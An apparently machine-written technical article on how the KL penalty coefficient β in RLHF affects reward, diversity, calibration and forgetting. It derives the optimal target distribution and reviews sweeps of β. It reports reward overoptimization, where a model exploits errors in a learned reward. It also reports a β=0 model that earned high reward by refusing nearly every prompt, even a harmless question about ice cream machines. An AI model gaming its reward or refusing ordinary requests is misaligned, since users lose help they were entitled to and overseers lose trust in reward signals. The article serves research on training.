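# How the KL penalty in RLHF affects reward, generalization, diversity, calibration and forgetting

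## The penalty, the reference model and what is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer. RLHF shifts the probabilities toward answers that people like better. Most versions also penalize the model for moving its probabilities away from those of a frozen earlier copy, called the reference model. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. Practitioners often assume that lowering β improves performance and raising it makes the output more varied. Testing that assumption requires an exact definition of the penalty and of what researchers count as performance and variety.

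### Three stages of training

The usual procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a model trained to predict text from a large corpus and train it further on good example answers. Later training starts from the resulting model, and a frozen copy of it normally becomes the reference model.

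The next step is reward modeling. The fine-tuned model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a human labeler picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, labelers prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and σ is the logistic function. Labelers would therefore choose an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88% of the time.

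In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. But the reward model only estimates what people want, so the model can learn to write answers that score well but read badly. The KL penalty is the usual way to limit this. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took it from control theory and used it on networks that generated melodies and molecules. One of their stated aims was to produce diverse samples. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, with a reward learned from human comparisons.

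Their results also show how rough such a reward can be. The hired labelers agreed with the researchers on the best of four summaries only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The trained summarizers mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, perhaps because some labelers used copying as a quick check of accuracy.

### The objective

Training in the last stage looks for the model π that maximizes

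E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is an answer sampled from the model in training, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E is the average over prompts and answers. π_ref is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. β converts this divergence into reward points. The objective has an exact maximizer, called the target distribution, which reweights the reference model's probabilities according to reward.

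At β = 0 the reference model drops out of the objective, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. Some developers still set β to zero, and Lambert's course lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* lists several 2026 recipes that do. He links the penalty's smaller role to verifiable rewards, where an automatic check of the answer replaces the reward model and makes errors in the score harder to exploit.

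In the training code the penalty takes the form of a deduction from the score of each sampled answer:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Suppose an answer is now four times as probable under the model as under the reference model. With β at 0.05, the deduction is 0.05 × log 4, or about 0.07 points. If an answer has become less probable than under the reference model, the logarithm is negative and the deduction becomes a small bonus. The average deduction over the model's own answers is β times the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues either fixed β or adjusted it during training to hold the divergence near a target.

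### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log[ P(y) / Q(y) ]

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. If training moves these probabilities to 90% and 10%, the reverse KL, which is the divergence of the trained model from the reference, is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. The forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's, and is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats. The gap between the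 two grows as the trained model's probability of B falls toward zero.

| Trained model's probabilities for A and B | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90%, 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99%, 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 100%, 0% | 0.69 | infinite |

If the trained model drops an answer that the reference model would have given half the time, the forward KL is infinite, while the reverse KL is only 0.69 nats. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard names for this contrast, calling forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. Reverse KL is larger in the opposite case. If the reference model gave B a probability of only 1% and the trained model raised it to 50%, the reverse KL would be 1.61 nats. A reverse KL penalty therefore penalizes new behavior much more heavily than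 lost behavior.

The penalty is light but not zero. If a model always returns the same answer, its reverse KL is minus the logarithm of the reference model's probability for that answer. That probability may be tiny, because real answers run to many tokens. If it is one in a million, the KL is 13.8 nats, which subtracts 0.69 reward points at β = 0.05. Whether a model settles on a single answer despite this penalty depends on how much reward the answer brings.

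RLHF uses reverse KL because it can be estimated from the answers the model already generates during reinforcement learning. As Lambert explains, the training code only needs to compute the probability of those tokens under both models and take the difference of the logarithms. Forward KL would require answers sampled from the reference model. Supervised fine-tuning uses forward KL because its samples come from a fixed set of example answers.

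### Two other ways of using preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, keeps β and does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning step. The derivation turns the exact solution of the objective around, so that an answer's reward becomes β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss on pairs, where y_w is the answer the labeler chose and y_l the one the labeler rejected:

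loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

The DPO loss falls as the model raises the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. For a reward difference of one point, the two log-ratios must differ by 10 at β = 0.1, but only by 2 at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference, as in RLHF. However, the DPO loss uses only the answers in the data set, so training never directly measures drift on other answers the model could give.

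Best-of-n sampling does not change any model. The fine-tuned model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. It takes a lot of compute to run, but it is a useful experimental control because it applies the same reward model without reinforcement learning. A difference between its results and those of RLHF therefore suggests an effect of the training rather than the reward model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used it as a control with n = 16.

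### Measures of performance

Performance usually means win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge who sees the prompt prefers the model's output to a reference answer. The reference answer is a fixed text, often written by a person, and is distinct from the reference model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), people judged summaries of Reddit posts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback won 61% of its comparisons with the original posters' summaries, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. Part of the advantage of models trained on human feedback came from writing longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered the preference for their summaries by about 5%. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, after checking it against human preferences.

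The reward model's score can keep rising after the win rate has stopped rising or begun to fall. Researchers call this overoptimization, and they cannot detect it from the reward model's score alone.

Researchers measure generalization by comparing performance on prompts like those in training with performance on prompts from another source. Kirk and colleagues trained on Reddit posts and tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. The generalization gap is the Reddit score minus the news score, so a model that wins 60% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 40% on news has a gap of 20 points. The gap needs to be read alongside the two scores, because a model that wins 20% on both has no gap but performs worse on both.

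### Measures of diversity

Diversity can be measured among repeated answers to one prompt or among answers to different prompts. To measure per-input diversity, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts, computed a diversity score within each set of 16, and averaged the scores. To measure across-input diversity, they took the first output for each prompt and scored those 500 outputs together. A model that gives each prompt a different answer, but repeats that answer whenever it sees the same prompt, could have high across-input diversity and low per-input diversity.

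They used several scores because texts can differ in several ways. Distinct n-grams counts the different runs of one to five tokens in a set of texts, with a correction for a bias toward short outputs. Sentence-embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors that represent the texts' meanings. The entailment-based score uses a classifier to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and it rises with more contradictions and fewer implications. "Rain cancelled the trip" and "Bad weather called off the outing" share almost no words but mean nearly the same thing, so they count as diverse on n-grams and as near-duplicates on embeddings. "The bill passed" and "The bill failed" look similar on n-grams but differ sharply on the entailment-based score.

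None of these scores measures quality, so a model that produced random words would score very well on distinct n-grams. Most diversity metrics also change with response length, which is a problem because models trained by RLHF tend to write longer responses.

### Calibration and forgetting

A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. For a language model, the confidence may be the probability it assigns to an answer option or a figure it states in words. To get a single number, researchers sort n predictions into M bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

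ECE = Σₘ ( |Bₘ| / n ) · | acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ) |

|Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc the share of them that are correct, and conf their average confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.55. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that the result can change with the number of bins, so small differences between studies carry little weight.

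Forgetting is a fall in benchmark scores on tasks the new training did not target. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reported an early case. After RLHF, the models did worse than GPT-3 on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. The paper called such losses an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced them by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text. KL divergence is a different quantity because it is measured on the prompts used in training, while forgetting is measured on other tasks.

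### The belief about β

Two claims support the view that β trades performance against diversity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains that a small β permits more aggressive optimization of the reward. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty "acts as an entropy bonus" and deters the model from collapsing to a single mode. Rafailov and colleagues also credited it with maintaining diversity.

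*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes the negative of the reverse KL as the sum of the trained model's entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly, and the average log-probability of its answers under the reference model. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, since the best model gives every answer some probability above zero as long as the reference model does. That guarantee is weak, because a model can satisfy it while giving one answer 99.9% of the probability. The second term also favors answers that are likely under the reference model, so a narrow reference model pulls the trained model toward narrow output.

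Other authors are more cautious. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) says that the motivation for the penalty is not widely understood, though it also argues that the penalty prevents collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward creates a pressure toward collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to do so. When Kirk and colleagues raised β to see whether diversity would return, per-input diversity fell, which is hard to reconcile with the objective as written.

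## What the mathematics predicts for each penalty strength

To tell whether Kirk and colleagues' result conflicts with the objective, we need to know the best possible model under that objective at each β, which we can derive exactly in a few lines of algebra.

### The distribution that maximizes the objective

Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. The objective is then a sum over all possible answers:

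J(π) = Σ π(y) · ( r(y) − β · log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] )

The reward r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), so the reward and the penalty fit inside one logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The product π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) does not sum to 1 over all answers, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, Z, makes it one:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

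With π_β in place, the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

Z does not depend on π, so training can change only the KL term, which is smallest when π matches π_β. The target distribution is therefore π_β, the reference model's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalized. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximizing under a constraint, and calls the result the reference model tilted exponentially by the reward.

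The last equation also means that maximizing reward minus the penalty is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL of the trained model from the target π_β. The penalty measures divergence from the reference model instead, so it is usually above zero even when the model matches the target exactly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, therefore treat RLHF as matching a distribution and ask whether the target distribution is itself diverse.

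At a very large β, exp(r/β) is close to 1 for every answer, so the target is nearly the same as the reference model. As β approaches zero, the target concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the reference model could produce. Training only approximates the target for a language model, because nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible text.

### The odds between two answers

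Z cancels when one target probability is divided by another:

π_β(y₁) / π_β(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] / β )

GX-Chen and colleagues draw two conclusions from this ratio. The first is that differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. Suppose two answers have the same probability under the reference model, and their rewards differ by 0.1. Under the target, the higher-reward answer is 1.1 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, it is more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

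When two answers have the same reward, the exponential factor in their odds is 1, so the target keeps the reference model's odds between them at every β. This is common with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. If the reference model produces a familiar proof 15 times as often as an equally correct but unusual one, the target does too, whether β is 1 or 0.001. Lowering β moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones, in proportion to the probability each correct answer already had.

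A fall in total entropy can therefore be harmless. If four answers start out equally likely and two are correct, the target at β = 0.1 gives the correct pair 99.995% of the probability. Entropy halves from 1.39 to 0.69 nats, but the two correct answers remain equally likely. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) also notes that entropy lost through higher accuracy need not mean less diversity among correct responses.

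When the reference model favors one answer and the reward favors the other, a single value of β makes them equally likely:

β = [ r(y₂) − r(y₁) ] / [ log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) ]

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One peak had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The formula gives a crossover at β ≈ 0.13, where the two peaks are equally probable. As predicted, the lower-reward peak was more probable at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward peak at β = 0.10.

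### An 80/20 preference at different values of β

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, connect these odds to the people whose judgments produced the reward. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer y to the only alternative. A reward model that fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly gives the two answers rewards that differ by log[ p / (1 − p) ], so exp(r(y)) is proportional to p. Putting this into the formula for the target gives their Proposition 3.1:

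π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and 80% of raters prefer one of them, the odds in favor of that answer are 4^(1/β) to 1. In the table, the minority answer's reward is zero, so the majority answer's reward is log 4, or 1.39 points.

| β | Probability of the majority answer | Chance that two samples differ | KL from the reference (nats) | Expected reward |
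|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 80% | 32% | 0.19 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 11% | 0.47 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 0.0002% | 0.69 | 1.39 |

At β = 1, the target matches the raters' split. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 adds only 0.08 points of reward, about 12% of the total possible gain over the reference model. But it also cuts the chance that two samples differ from about 1 in 9 to about 1 in 500,000.

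The small gain in reward per nat of KL at low β is a general property of the objective. No distribution can have a higher expected reward than π_β at the same KL, because it would then score higher on the objective that π_β maximizes. The targets for different values of β therefore trace the reward–KL frontier, the highest expected reward possible at each KL from the reference model. The slope of this frontier at π_β is β, so a small increase in KL adds reward at a rate of about one point per nat near β = 1 and a tenth of a point per nat near β = 0.1.

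Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises preference shares to a power between 10 and 100. They also extend the result to more than two answers, with p now standing for the share of people who like an answer best. In one of their examples, 55% of people choose one policy for reducing income inequality, and three other policies get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reference model gives all four policies equal probability and β = 0.1, the target gives the leading policy a probability of 99.996%.

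Sharpening can also hurt problem solving. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use one technique and 40% use another, but only the less popular one works. At β = 0.1 the target would use the working technique in about 1.7% of attempts, compared with 40% if it followed the raters' split.

The outcome also depends on how lopsided the preference is. Slocum and colleagues argue that the target would choose one of two synonyms nearly every time even if raters only slightly preferred it. For a 51/49 preference, the formula gives the preferred word a probability of 98% at β = 0.01 but only 60% at β = 0.1, so their claim holds only near the bottom of the typical range of β. All these figures assume a reward on the Bradley-Terry scale. The target depends on r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

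### One coefficient for two terms

The KL penalty both rewards entropy and favors answers that are likely under the reference model. With the coefficient attached, the two parts are

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the trained model's entropy, and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y) over the trained model's answers.

Slocum and colleagues give the entropy term its own coefficient, α, and leave β on the cross-entropy. The best distribution then becomes

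π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp( r(y)/α )

α controls how sharply the model responds to reward, and the ratio β/α controls how much the reference model counts. The ordinary penalty sets α equal to β, which fixes the exponent on π_ref at 1. A developer who lowers β so that reward can overcome the reference model's habits therefore also sharpens every difference in reward.

For example, 80% of raters could prefer answer A to answer B on each of two prompts, while the reference model gives A a probability of 5% on one prompt and 95% on the other.

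| β | Probability of A where the reference gives 5% | Probability of A where the reference gives 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 98.7% |
| 0.32 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | over 99.9999% |

No single β produces 80% on both prompts. Setting α to 1 and removing the cross-entropy term would achieve this, but the reference model, which keeps the text readable, would then have no influence. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tried a penalty of this kind on OPT-1.3B, a small open language model. The model's perplexity, which is high when the individual tokens of a text are improbable, was about 2,340, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty, and the output did not read like natural language. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, keeps the cross-entropy term and sets α above β.

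### The objective as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalizes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the target distribution has this form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the target multiplies the reference model's probability for each text by the probability that the text is inoffensive, and renormalizes. Sampling from the reference model and keeping only inoffensive texts would give the same distribution.

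At β = 0.1 the likelihood is raised to the tenth power. That would be the correct Bayesian update if ten independent readers had each judged the text inoffensive, so a developer who has only one judgment is counting it ten times. This is why the target at β = 0.1 is much more certain than the raters in the 80/20 example. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the range in similar terms, from treating the evidence as absolute truth when the penalty is weak to making only a modest update when it is strong.

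With no KL penalty, there is no prior, and Korbak and colleagues show that the best model then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. They stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration during training, so it is a separate problem from errors in the reward model or too little exploration. They acknowledge that one might want only the best output for a translation or a summary, but argue that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often of poor quality.

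The Bayesian reading justifies having a penalty, but Korbak and colleagues say it offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as the penalty's strength, β. They also say it does not yet explain why reward during RLHF grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as Bai and colleagues found.

The formula for the target suggests a partial explanation. If rewards under the reference model follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the target's average reward exceeds the reference model's by σ²/β, and its KL from the reference is σ²/(2β²). The gain in reward is then σ · √(2 · KL), which is the observed shape. However, a training run would follow this curve only if it passed close to the targets for successively smaller values of β, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that.

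### Preference collapse

The 80/20 example assumed a reference model with no preference of its own. Xiao and colleagues examine what happens when it has one. Their standard is preference matching, in which a model gives two answers in the same proportions as people prefer them. At β = 1 the target's probability for answer y₁, out of the two, is

p_ref(y₁) · p_reward(y₁) / [ p_ref(y₁) · p_reward(y₁) + p_ref(y₂) · p_reward(y₂) ]

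where p_ref is the reference model's split between the answers and p_reward is the split implied by the reward model. The result matches p_reward only if the reference model is evenly split.

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A. If the reference model gives A 99%, the target gives it 99.6%, which nearly eliminates the minority's answer. If the reference model gives A 1%, the target gives it only 2.3%, even though most people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this bias "preference collapse" and show that it occurs even with a perfect reward model. A larger β would not help, because it would pull the target back toward the reference model's 99% or 1%. Raising β undoes the sharpening that a small β causes, but it cannot add diversity that the reference model lacks.

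To see whether real models are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each of many prompts with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's split between the two responses was usually close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's was more even. The probability of a text falls with every token, so differences in length may be responsible, as Xiao and colleagues suggest. If each token has a probability of one half, a response that is 20 tokens longer is about a million times less likely, even if it expresses the same opinion. The splits are also limited evidence of lost opinions because a model can word any opinion in many ways. The variety of opinions in its output depends on the total probability of all the wordings of each one, which a comparison of two texts does not measure.

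Matching people's preferences is also not always the goal. Xiao and colleagues require it only for prompts without a single correct answer. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they used. They add that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error. When disagreement is random error, favoring the majority works like taking a vote and can improve the output.

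### How far the exact optimum describes trained models

These results assume, as Xiao and colleagues state, that the network can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one. The second assumption is especially doubtful at small β. The last equation of the derivation shows that a model π that differs from the target π_β scores β · KL(π ‖ π_β) lower on the objective. If the target splits evenly between two answers and the model always gives the same one, the difference is β · log 2. That is 0.07 points at β = 0.1 and 0.0007 points at β = 0.001, so the objective barely penalizes dropping the second answer when β is small.

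GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 at random. They gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format and 0 for anything else. Because the two numbers earn the same reward, the target keeps the reference model's odds between them at every β. Yet in ordinary training with β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number. Most of those runs settled on 1, which the model had favored from the start, and the rest on 2.

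Chance is a more likely cause of this collapse than the target. If one number happens to come up more often in a batch of samples, training can make it even more probable, and a small β does little to restore the balance. The target could explain the collapse only if the reference model almost always chose 1 to begin with, and even then it could not explain the runs that ended on 2. The choice of target still matters. When GX-Chen and colleagues adjusted the rewards so that the target gave both numbers equal probability, many runs kept producing both.

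Researchers disagree about whether reverse KL contributes to the loss of diversity. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that minimizing reverse KL to a target remains prone to settling on one of the target's peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute this tendency to models too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. In their simulations, a flexible distribution recovered both peaks. Language models are flexible, but during reinforcement learning they learn only from answers they sample. Once a model has stopped producing an answer, it gets no direct signal that the answer has become too rare. Both positions can therefore be right, because the optimum for a flexible model can include every peak even if training fails to reach it.

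A model can also end up more diverse than its target because training starts at the reference model and developers may stop it long before the objective reaches its maximum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 analysis of how to steer models trained to predict text, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the KL reaches a chosen limit. In runs stopped this way, the stopping point may affect diversity more than β does.

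In a small sweep by Xiao and colleagues, output entropy rose with the penalty strength, as the mathematics predicts. They trained Llama-2-7B with the ordinary penalty at β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the entropy was 0.92, 1.01 and 1.05 respectively. All three models stayed very close to the reference, with a reported KL of 0.05 or less, so the results are weak evidence about models that have moved further away. The average response also shortened from 131 to 108 tokens, which makes the entropy figures harder to compare.

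### The prediction for a sweep over β

As β increases, the target's expected reward and its KL from the reference model both fall, or stay constant if every answer has the same reward. Diversity can rise and then fall. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and 80% of raters prefer the less likely answer. At β = 0.1, two samples from the target almost never differ, because nearly all samples are the preferred answer. They differ half the time at β = 0.63, where the two answers are equally likely, and 43% of the time at β = 1. As β increases further, the rate falls toward 18%, which is the rate for the reference model, because the target increasingly gives the other answer.

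The derivation treats one prompt at a time, so it predicts per-input diversity but not across-input diversity. It also compares fully trained models, with the reward and the reference model held fixed. Under those conditions, if the reference model is more diverse than the model trained with a small β, a large enough β should raise per-input diversity toward the reference model's level.

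## Experiments that vary the penalty and measure reward

If training reached the exact optimum, the reward model's score would fall or stay level as β rose. That score only estimates quality, so an experiment on β also needs a measure of quality that training does not optimize. Human judgment would work, but it is expensive because people would have to compare answers from many stages of many training runs.

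### A large reward model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a reward model in place of the human labelers. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices. They then trained GPT-3 models to maximize the score of one of the smaller models, called the proxy, and could check the gold score at any point.

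As training continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The same thing happened with best-of-n sampling. The two scores diverge in one example, the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy scored a muddled sentence about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. The gold score on a single question is erratic, and for this one it was positive again at the best of 3,000, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

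For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted best was

R = d · ( a − b · log d )

Here R is the gold score, d is the square root of the KL from the reference model, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so the peak was higher and came at a larger KL. The best distance from the reference model therefore depends on how good the reward model is, so no single β can suit every reward model.

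### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues set β to zero in all of those runs. They varied it in a separate experiment, in which the trained model and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. The penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL. It affected only how much KL a run reached, which leveled off under the stronger penalties. They compare this effect to early stopping, in which developers end a run while it is still improving on its own objective.

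Suppose the gold score peaks at a KL of 20 nats. A developer could reach that peak by stopping an unpenalized run at 20 nats, or by choosing a β at which the KL settles there. A larger β that holds the KL at 8 nats would give the same gold score that the unpenalized run had at 8 nats. If β works this way, lowering it improves true quality up to a point and then harms it, and a developer can't tell from the learned reward where that point is.

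At the same KL, models trained with a penalty did have higher proxy scores than models trained without one, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was wider. The higher proxy scores fit the mathematics, since the target distribution has the highest proxy score possible at its KL. A penalty discourages drift that does not raise the proxy score, so the model gains more proxy score per nat of KL. In this experiment, though, the gold score was no higher. A developer who plotted only the proxy score against KL would have concluded that the penalty improved the model.

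There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that researchers fix before a run, and they varied the penalty at only one model size. PPO also limits how far each update can move the model from its own recent version, which slows the drift from the reference model even when β is zero. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues write that they do not know why. Another problem is that the gold model is a learned reward model. If it gives high scores to answers that merely look good, because the people who labeled its training data preferred them, those answers count as good in the experiment.

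### A sweep in which a stronger penalty raised the reward

In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) report a sweep that contradicts the mathematics even for learned reward. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models derived from Meta's open model LLaMA, varying only β. Each score below is an average over the last 400 answers of a run. A second reward model, which learned from different comparisons than the one used in training, scored the answers.

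| β | Average reward | Points below the best run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.86 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | −2.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | −2.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | −2.77 | 0.92 |
| 0.15 | −2.24 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | −1.85 | best run |
| 0.25 | −2.07 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | −2.21 | 0.36 |
| 0.35 | −2.18 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | −2.13 | 0.28 |

The sweep roughly fits the prediction that a stronger penalty lowers reward only from β = 0.2 upward. The run at β = 0 scored a full point lower than the run at β = 0.2, even though the objective at β = 0 is the reward alone and the best possible model under it must score at least as well as any model trained at β = 0.2. Without preference training, LLaMA-7B averaged −2.73 on test prompts from the same sources, so the four runs with the weakest penalties apparently gained nothing from training.

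Mukobi and colleagues attribute the low scores to unstable training at small β. Across their searches for good settings, the loss exploded in 37% of the RLHF runs, and only 15% raised the reward. Those searches also varied the learning rate and the batch size, so the percentages do not isolate the effect of β. Overoptimization is a less likely explanation, because the two reward models tended to score the same answer similarly, whereas overoptimization could raise the first model's score while lowering the second's.

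The sweep is weak evidence about exactly which β is best. Mukobi and colleagues tuned the other settings for their best run, which used β = 0.2, and kept them fixed for the sweep, so another β might have done better with a learning rate chosen for it. The difference between β = 0.2 and β = 0.25 could also be sampling error, since individual scores for their RLHF model had a standard deviation of about 1.8, which gives an average over 400 answers a standard error of about 0.09. The one-point drop to β = 0 is far too large to be sampling error, but each β had only one run, so an unlucky run could account for part of it.

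The same paper also tests the method it is named after, which does not use PPO. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model is trained on that answer with supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is a forward KL, so its coefficient is not directly comparable with the one in RLHF. Unlike in the PPO sweep, learned reward was highest at a coefficient of zero. At 0.35, it leveled off slightly lower. A weak penalty therefore doesn't necessarily reduce learned reward, and the lower reward at weak penalties in the PPO sweep probably came from the training algorithm.

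The model trained without a penalty earned high reward despite giving poor answers. When a user asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, it replied that the content violated community standards. It gave nearly the same reply to almost every prompt that people had written to provoke harmful output. GPT-4 rated models trained with a wide range of intermediate coefficients about equally well and those at the extremes worse, though the error bars were wide.

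These results show two ways a small β can go wrong. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, training at β = 0 raised the learned reward, but the model went on to overoptimize it by exploiting the reward model's errors. In the PPO sweep by Mukobi and colleagues, training at β = 0 failed to raise even the learned reward. The learned reward curve shows this failure but not overoptimization.

### Two algorithms with nearly the same frontier

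If instability in PPO can hide the effect of β, a different algorithm might trade reward against KL more efficiently. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, tested this idea. PPO deducts the penalty from the reward and then trains on the result. Their algorithm, KLQ, builds the penalty into its estimate of how much reward each possible next token will lead to:

Q(s, a) = β · log[ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] + V(s)

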